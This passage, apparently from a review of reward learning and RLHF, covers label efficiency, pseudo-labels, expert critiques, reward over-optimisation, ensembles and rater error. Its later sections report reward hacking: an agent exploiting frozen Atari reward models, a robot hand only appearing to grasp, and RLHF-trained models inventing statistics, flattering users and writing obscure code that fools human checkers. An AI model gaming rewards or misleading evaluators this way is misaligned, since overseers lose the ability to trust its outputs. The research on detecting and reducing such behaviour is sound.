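Comparing every new answer with one from the fixed reference fails when the reference is poor, because the new answer nearly always wins and you can't tell from the labels which of the new answers is best. Li and Yan instead compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous version, so the answer it is compared with gets better as the policy improves. The regret then grows like T to the power (β + 1)/(β + 2), which is close to √T when the penalty is small, and no longer depends exponentially on r/β. The proof covers a single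 prompt and a fixed list of answers. Part of the bound grows with the square of the number of answers, so it isn't useful in practice for a language model, which can write far too many different answers.

In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) add a bonus for answers unlike those in earlier comparisons. Their regret bound has a term that grows like √(dT/γ), where d is the number of features and γ measures how well the comparisons cover all of them. They present this as an improvement on the usual d√T when coverage is good, but the theorem doesn't establish one. Their assumptions limit the length of each feature vector to 1, so γ can't exceed 1/d, and the new term is never smaller than the old one, except perhaps by a logarithmic factor.

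Their experiments are more informative. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, again with a reward model as the rater. The version with the bonus beat the starting model in 74.1 per cent of comparisons on prompts like those used in training, against 72.5 per cent for a version that also collected fresh labels but had no bonus. On more varied prompts, the figures were 92.8 and 91.2 per cent. On programming problems, where the label depended on which program passed more tests, the bonus raised the success rate from 57.6 to 62.5 per cent on easy problems and from 8.7 to 9.7 per cent on hard ones. These gains are modest and can't be converted into a number of labels saved, but both versions in the comparison trained online.

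### Choosing what a robot tries

A language model can write 16 answers to a prompt and show the rater only two. But a robot has to carry out a behaviour before anyone can judge it, so the robot has to choose which behaviours to try as well as which to show the rater.

*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) combines the two choices. The agent learns to predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions, and uses these predictions to score possible plans before acting. A plan's score is its predicted reward plus bonuses for uncertainty about the reward, the surroundings and what happens after the plan ends. The agent therefore prefers behaviour that looks promising but is not yet well understood. It chooses questions in a similar way, searching all the behaviour collected so far for pairs of clips with high predicted reward and high uncertainty.

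The researchers tested this on ten simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a door and using a hammer. The success rate, averaged over training, was 76.1 per cent, compared with 62.6 per cent for a version that ignored uncertainty both in planning and in choosing questions. Two established methods that don't plan ahead scored about 61 per cent. When the researchers removed only the rule for choosing questions, the score fell to 69.3 per cent, so about half of the improvement depended on asking better questions.

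The benefit varied widely between tasks. Choosing questions raised the success rate from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent at sweeping an object into a hole, but only from 68.9 to 70.7 per cent at opening a door. Each task had between 5 and 15 runs, so many of these figures are uncertain by ten points or more. A bad rule for choosing questions could also do harm, as choosing by entropy cut the success rate at opening the door to 0.1 per cent. The labels in all these tests came from the true reward, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work when people make mistakes.

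## How can more be learned from each judgement?

Even a well-chosen comparison gives at most one bit of information, because the rater picks one of two options. A reward model can learn more from the same number of labels if it also uses behaviour that nobody has judged, information already encoded in a language model, or the rater's reasons.

### Behaviour that nobody has judged

In the 2017 Atari experiments, raters saw at most 0.55 per cent of what the agent did. The rest was unlabelled, but the agent had already produced it, so learning from it would have taken only computing time.

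At the start of training, a simulated robot moves at random and gives the rater little to compare, because two clips of a robot twitching look equally bad. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, therefore let the robot explore before anyone judged it. For the first 10,000 steps its reward was

r = log(distance to the k-th most similar situation so far)

which is high when the robot gets into a position unlike its earlier ones. By the time the rater saw the first clips, they showed more varied and coherent movements.

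PEBBLE also reuses old experience, whereas the 2017 method trained the policy only on its latest behaviour. PEBBLE stores everything the robot does and recalculates the reward for every stored step each time the reward model changes. A new label can therefore change what the policy learns from all the robot's past behaviour.

On three simulated walking and running tasks, training with 1,400 synthetic labels matched training the same algorithm on the true reward. An updated version of the 2017 method fell short of its own true-reward result, even with up to 2,100 labels. The researchers also taught a few behaviours themselves. Hopper, the one-legged robot, did a backflip after 50 of their choices, compared with 900 in 2017. They showed this on video but gave no success rate. A two-legged robot trained on the programmed reward got the maximum score by walking on one leg, but with 200 human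 choices it learned to use both.

PEBBLE's reward model learned only from labelled pairs. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) added pseudo-labels, which are the reward model's own predictions for unlabelled pairs. It keeps only predictions made with at least 99 per cent confidence, or 99.9 per cent on some tasks. This complements active querying, in which the rater judges pairs on which several reward models disagree.

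When a reward model is trained on its own predictions, a pseudo-label with 99 per cent confidence gives a gradient of only 0.01 on the rewards, so the model learns little from it. SURF makes the label more useful by taking it from two full clips and applying it to shortened versions, on the assumption that a person would still prefer the same one. If this removes a fifth of each clip and the reward gap shrinks in proportion, from 4.6 to 3.7, the predicted probability falls to 97.5 per cent and the gradient becomes about two and a half times as large. Training the model to make the same choice from less of each clip should also discourage it from relying on a single moment.

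On a task in which a robot arm opens a window, SURF performed as well with 400 labels as training on the true reward, whereas PEBBLE alone needed 2,500 labels to do so. In tests with 50 to 400 labels, SURF helped most with 50 and 100. All the labels came from a program that made no mistakes. With real raters, the reward model is more likely to be confidently wrong, and pseudo-labels then reinforce the error. For example, if the reward model has learned to prefer long answers, it will label a long, wrong answer as better than a short, accurate one, and nobody will check that label.

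When success is rare, the still cruder guess that every unlabelled step is a failure can work. Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, used this guess to train a simulated robot arm on about 8,000 recorded episodes for each of four tasks, such as putting an object into a box. For each task, 16 to 47 successful episodes had labels showing at every step whether the arm had completed the task. Some of the unlabelled episodes were also successful, but the guess was right for most of their steps, because an episode ended 20 steps after success and most of it came before the task was complete.

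The resulting policies came close to policies trained on the true reward. Without the unlabelled episodes, some did no better than policies that only copied the successful episodes. With the unlabelled episodes, using eight times as many annotations made almost no difference. However, the researchers also annotated another 59 to 101 episodes per task to choose between reward models. The total of 95 to 117 episodes per task is still small, but well above the number annotated for training.

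Konyushkova and colleagues also found that an inaccurate reward model can be good enough, depending on how the policy learns from it. One algorithm, which imitates recorded actions and uses the reward only to decide which ones to imitate more, performed well despite the errors. Another algorithm learned nothing useful from the same kind of reward.

### Pseudo-labels for written answers

Language models can learn from answers that nobody has compared, including large collections that people wrote for other purposes. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives each of these answers a pseudo-label. The method finds the score that best separates chosen from rejected answers in the labelled pairs, then labels each remaining answer good if it scores above that threshold and bad if it scores below. Training relies on the labelled pairs at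 first and gradually gives more weight to the pseudo-labels.

Given 1 per cent of the UltraFeedback preference dataset, this method beat established methods given 10 per cent. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when people disagree. Lee and colleagues warn that when a language model labels training data, its biases can spread in a feedback loop. Pseudo-labels carry a similar risk.

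Using one cutoff for every prompt can also fail because comparisons between answers to the same prompt don't determine the overall level of reward. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, illustrate this with a reward model that scores two answers to one prompt 101 and 100, and two answers to another prompt 1 and 0. It ranks both pairs correctly, but a cutoff of 50 would count both answers to the first prompt as good and both answers to the second as bad. PerSPL therefore adds a penalty that pulls the average score of each labelled pair towards zero. If the gaps stay the same, both pairs end up with scores near 0.5 and −0.5, and a cutoff of zero separates the better answer from the worse one in each pair.

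PerSPL fits reward models to individual users, who each provide few labels. On two datasets of real people's choices, it picked the answer the user preferred 0.3 to 2.6 percentage points more often than the best of seven other methods. This modest gain suggests that the large savings in the robot experiments may depend partly on their error-free labels.

### What a pretrained model already knows

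A robot's reward model starts from nothing, so it has to learn even that falling over is bad from labels. A language model's pretraining data already includes many reviews, corrections and arguments about what makes writing good, so labels mainly have to teach it which qualities the raters care about. *GRAM* (2025) applies the same idea to the reward model itself by training it on unlabelled data as well as preferences.

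One way to measure this knowledge is to ask a language model that hasn't been trained as a reward model which of two answers is better. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, did this with HelpSteer3, a dataset of human choices. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 matched the human choice 60 per cent of the time, a 32-billion-parameter version 74 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-5 82 per cent. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on 164,000 labelled pairs reached 74 per cent, the same as the 32-billion-parameter model without that training.

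Pretraining also lets developers build a generative reward model, which writes an assessment before it picks an answer or gives a score. Developers can give it grading instructions in plain language, and it can learn from written comments.

### Comments from an expert

A comment can show why a rater chose one answer over another. If a rater prefers the longer of two answers, the choice alone doesn't show whether the reason was length or accuracy, but the comment "The short answer gets the date wrong" points to accuracy.

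*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested how far such comments can reduce the number of expert judgements needed. It used two tasks with no answer key. In one, Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, wrote 1,000-word stories on suggested topics. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI safety research and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment.

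Stronger language models stood in for the human expert, with Claude Opus 4.1 judging the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 judging the plans. The judge wrote a detailed critique of each piece and then scored it from 0 to 100. The proxy reward came from a grader based on the same model as the policy, so Qwen graded Qwen's stories and Haiku graded Haiku's plans.

The researchers repeatedly trained the policy on the proxy's scores until the expert's scores stopped rising and began to fall, then paused to collect the expert's comments on the policy's latest work and update the proxy with them. Pausing in time was important because they found the damage hard to reverse once the policy had learned to exploit the proxy.

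They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (final score − starting score) / (best score − starting score)

The expert gave all these scores. The best score is what the policy reached when the expert graded all of its work during training, which took on the order of 100,000 gradings. This training raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. A method that raises the stories' average by 13.7 points therefore recovers 35 per cent of the gap.

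As a baseline, the researchers gave the proxy the expert's grading instructions but none of its comments, and used the expert only to show when training should stop. This recovered 8 per cent of the gap for Qwen and 39 per cent for Haiku, which had evidently already learned a lot about judging research plans.

The simplest way to use the comments was to change the proxy's instructions. The expert model read ten graded pieces and wrote a rubric. The researchers picked the pieces at random because choosing them by the proxy's uncertainty or error had not helped. They generated several rubrics, kept the three whose scores agreed best with the expert's, and combined them. For Qwen, this closed up to 35 per cent of the gap with about 3,000 expert gradings, 50 times fewer than direct training on the expert's scores. Most of those gradings were used for evaluation. Each rubric drew on only ten,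 while comparing the rubrics took 800 and each check on the policy took another 100.

Rubrics recovered about 35 per cent for Haiku too, with 30 times fewer gradings. But Haiku reached 39 per cent with the original instructions, so the rubrics added nothing. In both settings, later rounds of rubric writing brought little further improvement.

Fine-tuning the proxy worked much better. The researchers trained it to write the expert's whole assessment, including the critique and the score, and updated it at fixed intervals as the policy changed. For Qwen, the largest run started with 20,000 gradings, added 10,000 at each update, and recovered the whole gap with 3 times fewer gradings than direct training. The smallest run started with 3,000, added 1,500 at each update, and recovered about 80 per cent of the gap with up to 20 times fewer gradings. For Haiku, a run of that smallest size recovered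 the whole gap with 10 times fewer.

| How the proxy learned | Qwen3-8B, stories | Claude Haiku 4.5, plans |
|---|---|---|
| Grading instructions only | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics based on comments | up to 35%, 50 times fewer gradings | up to 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, smallest run | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, largest run | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

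Fine-tuning Qwen on only a few examples made its grades agree less with the expert's, so the first batch needs to be large. Updating the proxy also mattered. When the researchers restarted the policy, a proxy trained only on the starting policy's stories could not recover the whole gap, but proxies from the next two rounds could.

### Why scores alone were fragile

To test whether the comments were necessary, Ye and Benton trained another Qwen proxy to predict only the expert's scores, using as many gradings as in the largest run. Each update brought the proxy back into agreement with the expert, but the policy was over-optimising again within 200 training steps.

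A likely reason is that scores, like choices, can fit several different rules. Suppose the expert likes stories with surprising endings, and those stories also tend to have short paragraphs. A proxy trained only on scores can predict them quite well from paragraph length, and the policy will soon write short paragraphs that lead to a dull ending. A critique that praises the ending identifies what the expert liked, which remains useful when the policy starts writing differently.

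By contrast, the proxy recovered about 80 per cent of the gap from the expert's comments alone, as much as when it also saw the expert's scores. It read the comments while it graded a story and wrote its own assessment. The researchers discarded assessments that mentioned the comments, then trained the proxy to write the remaining ones without seeing the comments. Not needing scores could make the method easier to use with people, who often find it hard to score consistently.

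However, the score-only proxy lacked the expert's comments and also produced a number immediately, whereas the other proxies wrote an assessment first. Some of their robustness may come from this extra reasoning and not from the expert's comments. A proxy that wrote its own assessments but learned only from the expert's scores would separate the two effects, but Ye and Benton did not test one.

The savings are also measured in gradings rather than hours, and a critique takes longer to write than a score. Qwen's smallest run used about 7,500 gradings. If a person needed half an hour to read each story and write a critique, that would take 3,750 hours, or about two years of full-time work. Even with a 20-fold saving, collecting critiques could therefore be too expensive for a task that only a few experts can judge.

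The method has not been tested with human experts, for whom it is meant, because a model took the expert's role. Claude Opus can write thousands of long, well-organised critiques, and when it graded the same story repeatedly, its scores typically varied by only 4 to 5 points. Human experts write less, get tired and disagree with one another, and the reasons they give may not be what decided their judgement. In the research-plan task, the proxy and the expert also came from the same developer, which may have made it easier for the proxy to learn from the expert's comments.

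The same expert model also evaluated the final results, so they would not reveal whether a policy had learned to exploit that model's preferences. The results also don't show whether human readers would enjoy the stories more or whether the research plans would work. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and runs with identical data varied considerably, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

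### Critiques written by people

Other work from 2026 trains generative reward models on critiques that people wrote, to address a weakness of training them only on whether they choose the right answer. With just two options, a reward model can easily choose correctly for a bad reason, and training then reinforces the bad reason too.

In an example from Wang and colleagues, a reward model correctly preferred one of two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. Its critique described both answers as factually correct and praised the better one's structure, but a human critic wrote that the other answer contained historical errors. Wang and colleagues compared models' critiques with human ones and found that 26 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices came with a flawed critique, as did 34 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

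Their training method gives the reward model a bonus when it makes the right choice and the main points of its critique match the human one. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, checks the match. On 49 hand-labelled examples, it correctly judged whether a critique was sound 86 per cent of the time when it could compare it with the human critique, but only 49 per cent when it couldn't. The test was small, but the difference is large enough to suggest that human comments contain information GPT-5 mini couldn't work out without them.

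Most preference datasets have no critiques, so another network learns to predict the bonus for pairs without them. Wang and colleagues had to keep updating this network during training because its predictions became less accurate as the reward model's writing changed. Giving the bonus only for pairs with human critiques worked worse than not using the critiques at all.

The 7-billion-parameter reward model averaged 63.4 per cent over seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6 per cent without the bonus. The paper gives the first average as 64.8, but that doesn't match the seven scores it lists. The benefit looks larger when the reward model is used to train a policy. Four AI judges preferred the resulting policy's answers 52 per cent of the time on average, against 39 per cent for a policy whose reward model had learned only from choices. The remaining comparisons were ties.

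Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, keep more of what a critique contains. They trained on 60,000 pairs, of which 12,000 had human critiques. One network learns from the human critiques to list the points that a good critique of a given pair should make. Another checks whether the reward model's critique makes each point correctly, leaves it out or gets it wrong. The critique's score is

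2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m is the number of correct points, u the number left out and e the number of wrong ones. If the list has five points and a critique gets three right, it scores 0.75 if it leaves the other two out, and 0.6 if it gets them wrong. A share of this score goes into the reward, but only when the reward model also picks the right answer.

The checklist also helps when every attempt at a pair picks the wrong answer. All the attempts then earn the same reward, so the reward model can't learn from comparing them. EnGRICH shows the reward model which points one of its critiques missed or got wrong, without revealing the right choice, and has it try again. If the new attempt succeeds, it replaces the failed one.

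EnGRICH raised average accuracy across seven benchmarks from 65.9 per cent with choices alone to 69.2 per cent for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 67.4 to 70.3 per cent for a 12-billion-parameter model. Li and colleagues also ran Wang and colleagues' method on the same data. It was 0.3 points better than choices alone for the smaller model and 0.2 points worse for the larger one, so the gain that Wang and colleagues reported may not carry over to other models and data.

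Almost all of EnGRICH's improvement came from applying the checklists to the 48,000 pairs without human critiques. When the researchers used them only on the 12,000 pairs with critiques, the larger model averaged 67.4 per cent, the same as with choices alone. Results improved steadily as the number of human critiques rose from none to 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000.

A policy trained with the EnGRICH reward model also followed instructions better. Its score on the IFEval test rose from 84.8 per cent before training to 87.1 per cent after. With a reward model that had learned only from choices, the score fell to 83.7 per cent. These results are useful evidence because a program, not an AI judge, scores IFEval.

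People wrote the critiques for both methods, but AI models interpreted them. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max turned them into EnGRICH's checklists, so any remark it misread or left out was lost. Both experiments added critiques while keeping the number of choices fixed, so they can't show whether the raters' time would have been better spent on more choices.

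## How does training against a learned reward go wrong?

Whether raters give choices or critiques, the policy trains on predictions of their judgements, so it can earn undeserved reward in two ways. The reward model may predict approval that no rater would give (reward-model error), or the raters themselves may prefer the worse behaviour (rater error).

More labels of the same kind reduce reward-model error, because they bring the predictions closer to what raters say. They also help with rater error if the mistakes are random, but not if most raters make the same ones. Suppose each rater picks the worse of two answers 30 per cent of the time, at random. The majority of 101 raters will still pick the better one more than 99.99 per cent of the time. Now suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer the worse answer because it sounds more confident. The majority of 101 raters will pick the worse answer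 98 per cent of the time, and a larger crowd will pick it more often still. A reward model averages over many similar pairs instead of many votes on one pair, but it too averages out random errors and learns the shared bias.

There is good evidence that random errors do little harm. Aouad and colleagues proved that if raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, picking the answer with the most wins comes ever closer to picking the best one as comparisons accumulate. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues found that their human raters made mistakes on 5 to 10 per cent of comparisons. Adding random errors at that rate to otherwise perfect labels made little difference in most games. The exception was Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game in which the player seldom scores, so few comparisons are informative.

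### How the true score rises and then falls

In over-optimisation, the proxy reward keeps rising while the ground-truth evaluation falls. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three possible answers to a prompt, whose true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The starting model writes each of the first two 49 per cent of the time and the worst one 2 per cent. The learned reward gives 60 per cent of its weight to acceptability and 40 per cent to an irrelevant feature. If only the worst answer has that feature, with a score of 1, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer scores highest. This reward model would still do well in testing, because it ranks the two common answers correctly and only 4 per cent of random pairs include the third.

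Training changes which answers are common. With a drift penalty of strength 0.1, the optimal policy writes the best answer 78 per cent of the time, and average acceptability rises from 0.74 to 0.82. With a strength of 0.02, it writes the worst answer 86 per cent of the time, and average acceptability falls to 0.47. Average predicted reward rises from 0.45 to 0.53 with the stronger penalty and to 0.63 with the weaker one, so it can't be used to detect the fall in acceptability.

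Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human labels would have cost too much, they replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 comparisons labelled by the large one. They then optimized a language model's answers against each smaller model, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward.

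They measured how far the answers had moved from the starting model by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing among 1,000 answers gives d = 2.4 and choosing among 60,000 gives d = 3.2. The true score, relative to the starting model, followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

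Both constants come from fitting the curve to the results. Roughly, α describes how much true improvement the reward model provides at first, and β describes how strongly its errors reduce that improvement later. This β is unrelated to the strength of the drift penalty.

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best-of-n score is 0.9 at d = 1, peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, and returns to zero at d = 10. Beyond that, the chosen answers are worse than the untrained model's. These values are only for illustration, since reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers to each prompt. If α stays at 1, β has to be at least 0.16 for the peak to come within 60,000 answers.

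The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly after its peak. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it peaks at 1.4 when d = 2.7 and returns to zero at d = 7.4. Distances aren't comparable between the two methods, because reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same gain. At equal predicted reward, the two methods look more alike, though reinforcement learning reaches a higher peak.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

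Ordinary noise explains part of the gap between predicted and true improvement, but not why the true reward eventually falls. Suppose the predicted reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. Answers that score 2 points above average are then, on average, only 1 point better than average. Selecting answers with higher scores therefore gives half the predicted improvement, but it doesn't make the answers worse on average.

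Answer quality falls only if the reward model's errors grow as the policy moves away from the answers that raters compared. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher even after extra text stops helping. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments with the InstructGPT setup, where trained policies wrote very long answers when short ones would have been better.

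The effect of an imperfect reward on the true score depends on which behaviour the reward's errors favour, so the true score doesn't always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if every score is too high by the same amount, the ranking is still correct, so choosing the highest does no harm. It also summarises work by Khalaf and colleagues, who found conditions under which the true score falls from the start, or falls and then recovers.

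Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the true score and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits direct preference optimisation and related methods. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the decline can begin before the policy has completed one pass through its training data.

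### Correct labels, wrong reward

Atari games let researchers study reward-model error separately from labelling error, because a program can label clips without mistakes and the game score exposes any failure. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a Pong agent kept rallies going forever after learning from such error-free labels, all collected at the beginning of training.

Ibarz and colleagues produced similar failures on purpose. Their agents learned nine games from human demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons, which covered less than 1 per cent of their play. The researchers then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Although the new agents had a finished reward model from the start, they did no better than the original agents in any game, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private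 Eye. In those three games the predicted reward rose sharply while the real score collapsed. One weakness was that the reward models were less accurate over short intervals than over long ones, and in some games an agent could exploit reward that came at slightly the wrong moment.

Agents whose reward models were still receiving labels also exploited loopholes, but only temporarily. Once an agent used a trick often, the annotator saw clips of it and marked them as worse, and the next version of the reward model stopped rewarding the trick. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models.

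### How well do the remedies work?

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate what fresh labels are worth. If the developer replaces the reward model at regular intervals, so that k reward models each cover an equal share of the distance, the final score rises by

βd log k

In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.5, a policy that moves a distance of 4 gains 1.2 with one reward model, 2.6 with two and 4.0 with four. Each doubling adds the same amount, so each additional update adds less than the one before. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* likewise reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation but has diminishing gains. The estimate assumes that every new reward model is as reliable on the current policy as the original was on the starting model. The estimate can't hold indefinitely, because it implies that the best achievable score grows in proportion to the number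 of updates.

Ensembles are meant to reduce errors that differ between reward models. Suppose three reward models score a sound answer 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6, and a strange one 3, 3 and −1. The strange answer has the higher average, 1.67 against 1.5, but the lower minimum. A conservative rule scores each answer by its minimum, or by its average minus a penalty for disagreement.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested both conservative rules. With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers (d = 2.9), neither rule over-optimised, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Simple averaging did over-optimise with that much noise. In reinforcement learning, the conservative rules reduced over-optimisation but needed a small drift penalty to eliminate it. Using several complete reward models takes a lot of computing, but *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*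 (2024) found that one shared network with three small output layers did about as well as three separate networks. No ensemble can catch an error that all its members share. For example, if they have all learned from the same labels that longer answers are better, even the minimum score for a long answer will be too high.

The drift penalty is widely used, but in experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty on its own had the same effect as stopping training earlier. At a given distance from the starting model, it raised the predicted reward but not the true score. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. Stopping early is still useful if nobody can see where the true score peaks.

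The upper limit that Aouad and colleagues derived also indicates how far training should go. If every label is relevant to every prompt, 600 comparisons justify training to a KL divergence of about 7.1. With 500 times as many comparisons (300,000), that rises to about 13.3, which is less than double.

Larger reward models and more data also help, up to a point. Gao and colleagues found that β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many labels helped substantially, but training on the same labels four times didn't help. Larger policies gained less from training but over-optimised by about the same amount.

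All these methods either deal with the reward model's errors after the policy has found them or try to limit the damage. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search for the errors beforehand with a method called REFORM. A language model trained to write preferred answers proposes likely next words, and the search picks those that lower the predicted reward, which should produce a good answer with a bad score. A second language model is trained on the labels with every choice reversed, and picking the words that raise the predicted reward produces bad answers with good scores.

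REFORM does this for the 5 per cent of training pairs that the reward model ranks most confidently. It keeps the new answers that reverse the ranking, adds them to the data with the original ranking, and retrains the reward model. For Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, this increased the training data from 42,537 pairs to 46,790. A competing method of enlarging the data used 340,296 pairs.

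The retrained reward model was more robust on average when the researchers padded answers, repeated phrases or misspelled harmful words, though slightly less so when they put harmful words in capitals. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3 to 62.7 per cent on the Anthropic data, and from 68.8 to 67.0 per cent on another dataset. Each test had 512 pairs, so the drops are three and nine pairs and may be due to chance. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim to find every error, because there are too many possible texts for that to be practical. REFORM also doesn't correct rater error, because each new pair keeps the ranking that raters gave the old one.

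### When people approve of the wrong thing

Gao and colleagues say that their experiments leave out the mismatch between what raters choose and what they want. Their example is a simulated robot hand from OpenAI's 2017 work, which learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it. The reward model correctly predicted that raters would approve of what they saw. Thousands more comparisons of the same kind of video would have made its predictions of that approval more accurate, but a second camera angle might have solved the problem with far fewer comparisons.

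In experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, human raters caused a subtler failure by trying to be helpful. In Pong and Breakout, they favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent could sometimes gain by letting the ball drop, because the restart gave it an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game doesn't penalise death, and the agent became passive. They also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and the agent got stuck repeating those movements. Rewarding progress isn't always a mistake, since it worked well in the driving game Enduro in 2017, but an agent can repeat a promising start forever unless finishing earns more.

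A policy that produces text has more ways to look right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training makes wrong answers harder for people to detect. They chose two tasks with known correct answers and had people judge the answers the model gave before and after training, using 250 questions per task.

In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. The researchers trained it with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of such arguments, made without a time limit. The other had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then had three minutes to decide which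 answer was right.

In the programming task, another model of the same size wrote solutions to difficult problems. There were too few human judgements to train a reward model, so the researchers first watched how people checked programs and found that they wrote 2.4 simple tests on average. They therefore set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests in the dataset and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with human judgements almost as well as two people's judgements did with each other (0.59 against 0.63). Ten students with Python experience then had ten minutes to check each program and could run it on their own tests.

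| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy hardly changed. After training with the task-specific reward model, people were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than random guessing. The last column includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, to make the comparison fair.

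The trained reading model invented statistics, quoted selectively and kept its arguments consistent, whereas the original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so people had to rely on their own tests, and the code often passed all of them. In one example, its program passed every test that people wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the dataset's full tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent of the full tests, but usually failed the first test that a person wrote.

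Carelessness doesn't explain the results, since people spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for between 71 and 90 per cent of judges, depending on the setting. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

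The experiment doesn't cleanly separate the two kinds of error. The Chatbot Arena reward model was trained on human judgements of quite different conversations, and the programming reward was a hand-written imitation of human checking. Still, none of the judges in the experiment had provided labels for the reward, so the policies had learned something that works on people in general. The short time limits probably made the problem worse.

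Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's internal activity. A similar detector had scored 99.3 per cent, on a standard measure where guessing scores 50 per cent, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. On the models in this experiment, their detector did little better than guessing.

### Length and flattery

A preference for long answers can come from either kind of error. The reward model may reward length because informative answers are usually long. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this as a general weakness of reward models, which often learn what correlates with approval rather than what causes it. Asking raters to compare a concise answer with a padded version of it corrects this only if they choose the concise one. If they choose the padded one, the new labels strengthen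 the bias.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* added a correction for response length to the training objective and found that it did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse, possibly because the policy starts exploiting another feature that the reward overrates. Smaller models relied more on length than larger ones.

Flattery more often comes from rater error. People judging answers about whether their essay is good or their opinion is correct may honestly prefer the answer that agrees with them. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which people approved flawed answers because they were flattering, assertive or long. They also cite a study by Sharma and colleagues in which training for helpfulness made a model more sycophantic, or more inclined to tell users what they want to hear.

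A weak bias in the raters can become a strong bias in the policy. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer an answer that agrees with a mistaken user, and 40 per cent prefer one that corrects the mistake. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the agreeing answer a reward 0.41 higher than the correction. If the starting model wrote both answers equally often and the drift penalty has a strength of 0.1, the best policy agrees with the user 98 per cent of the time, even though the reward model matches the raters' 60/40 split exactly.

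### Disagreement among raters

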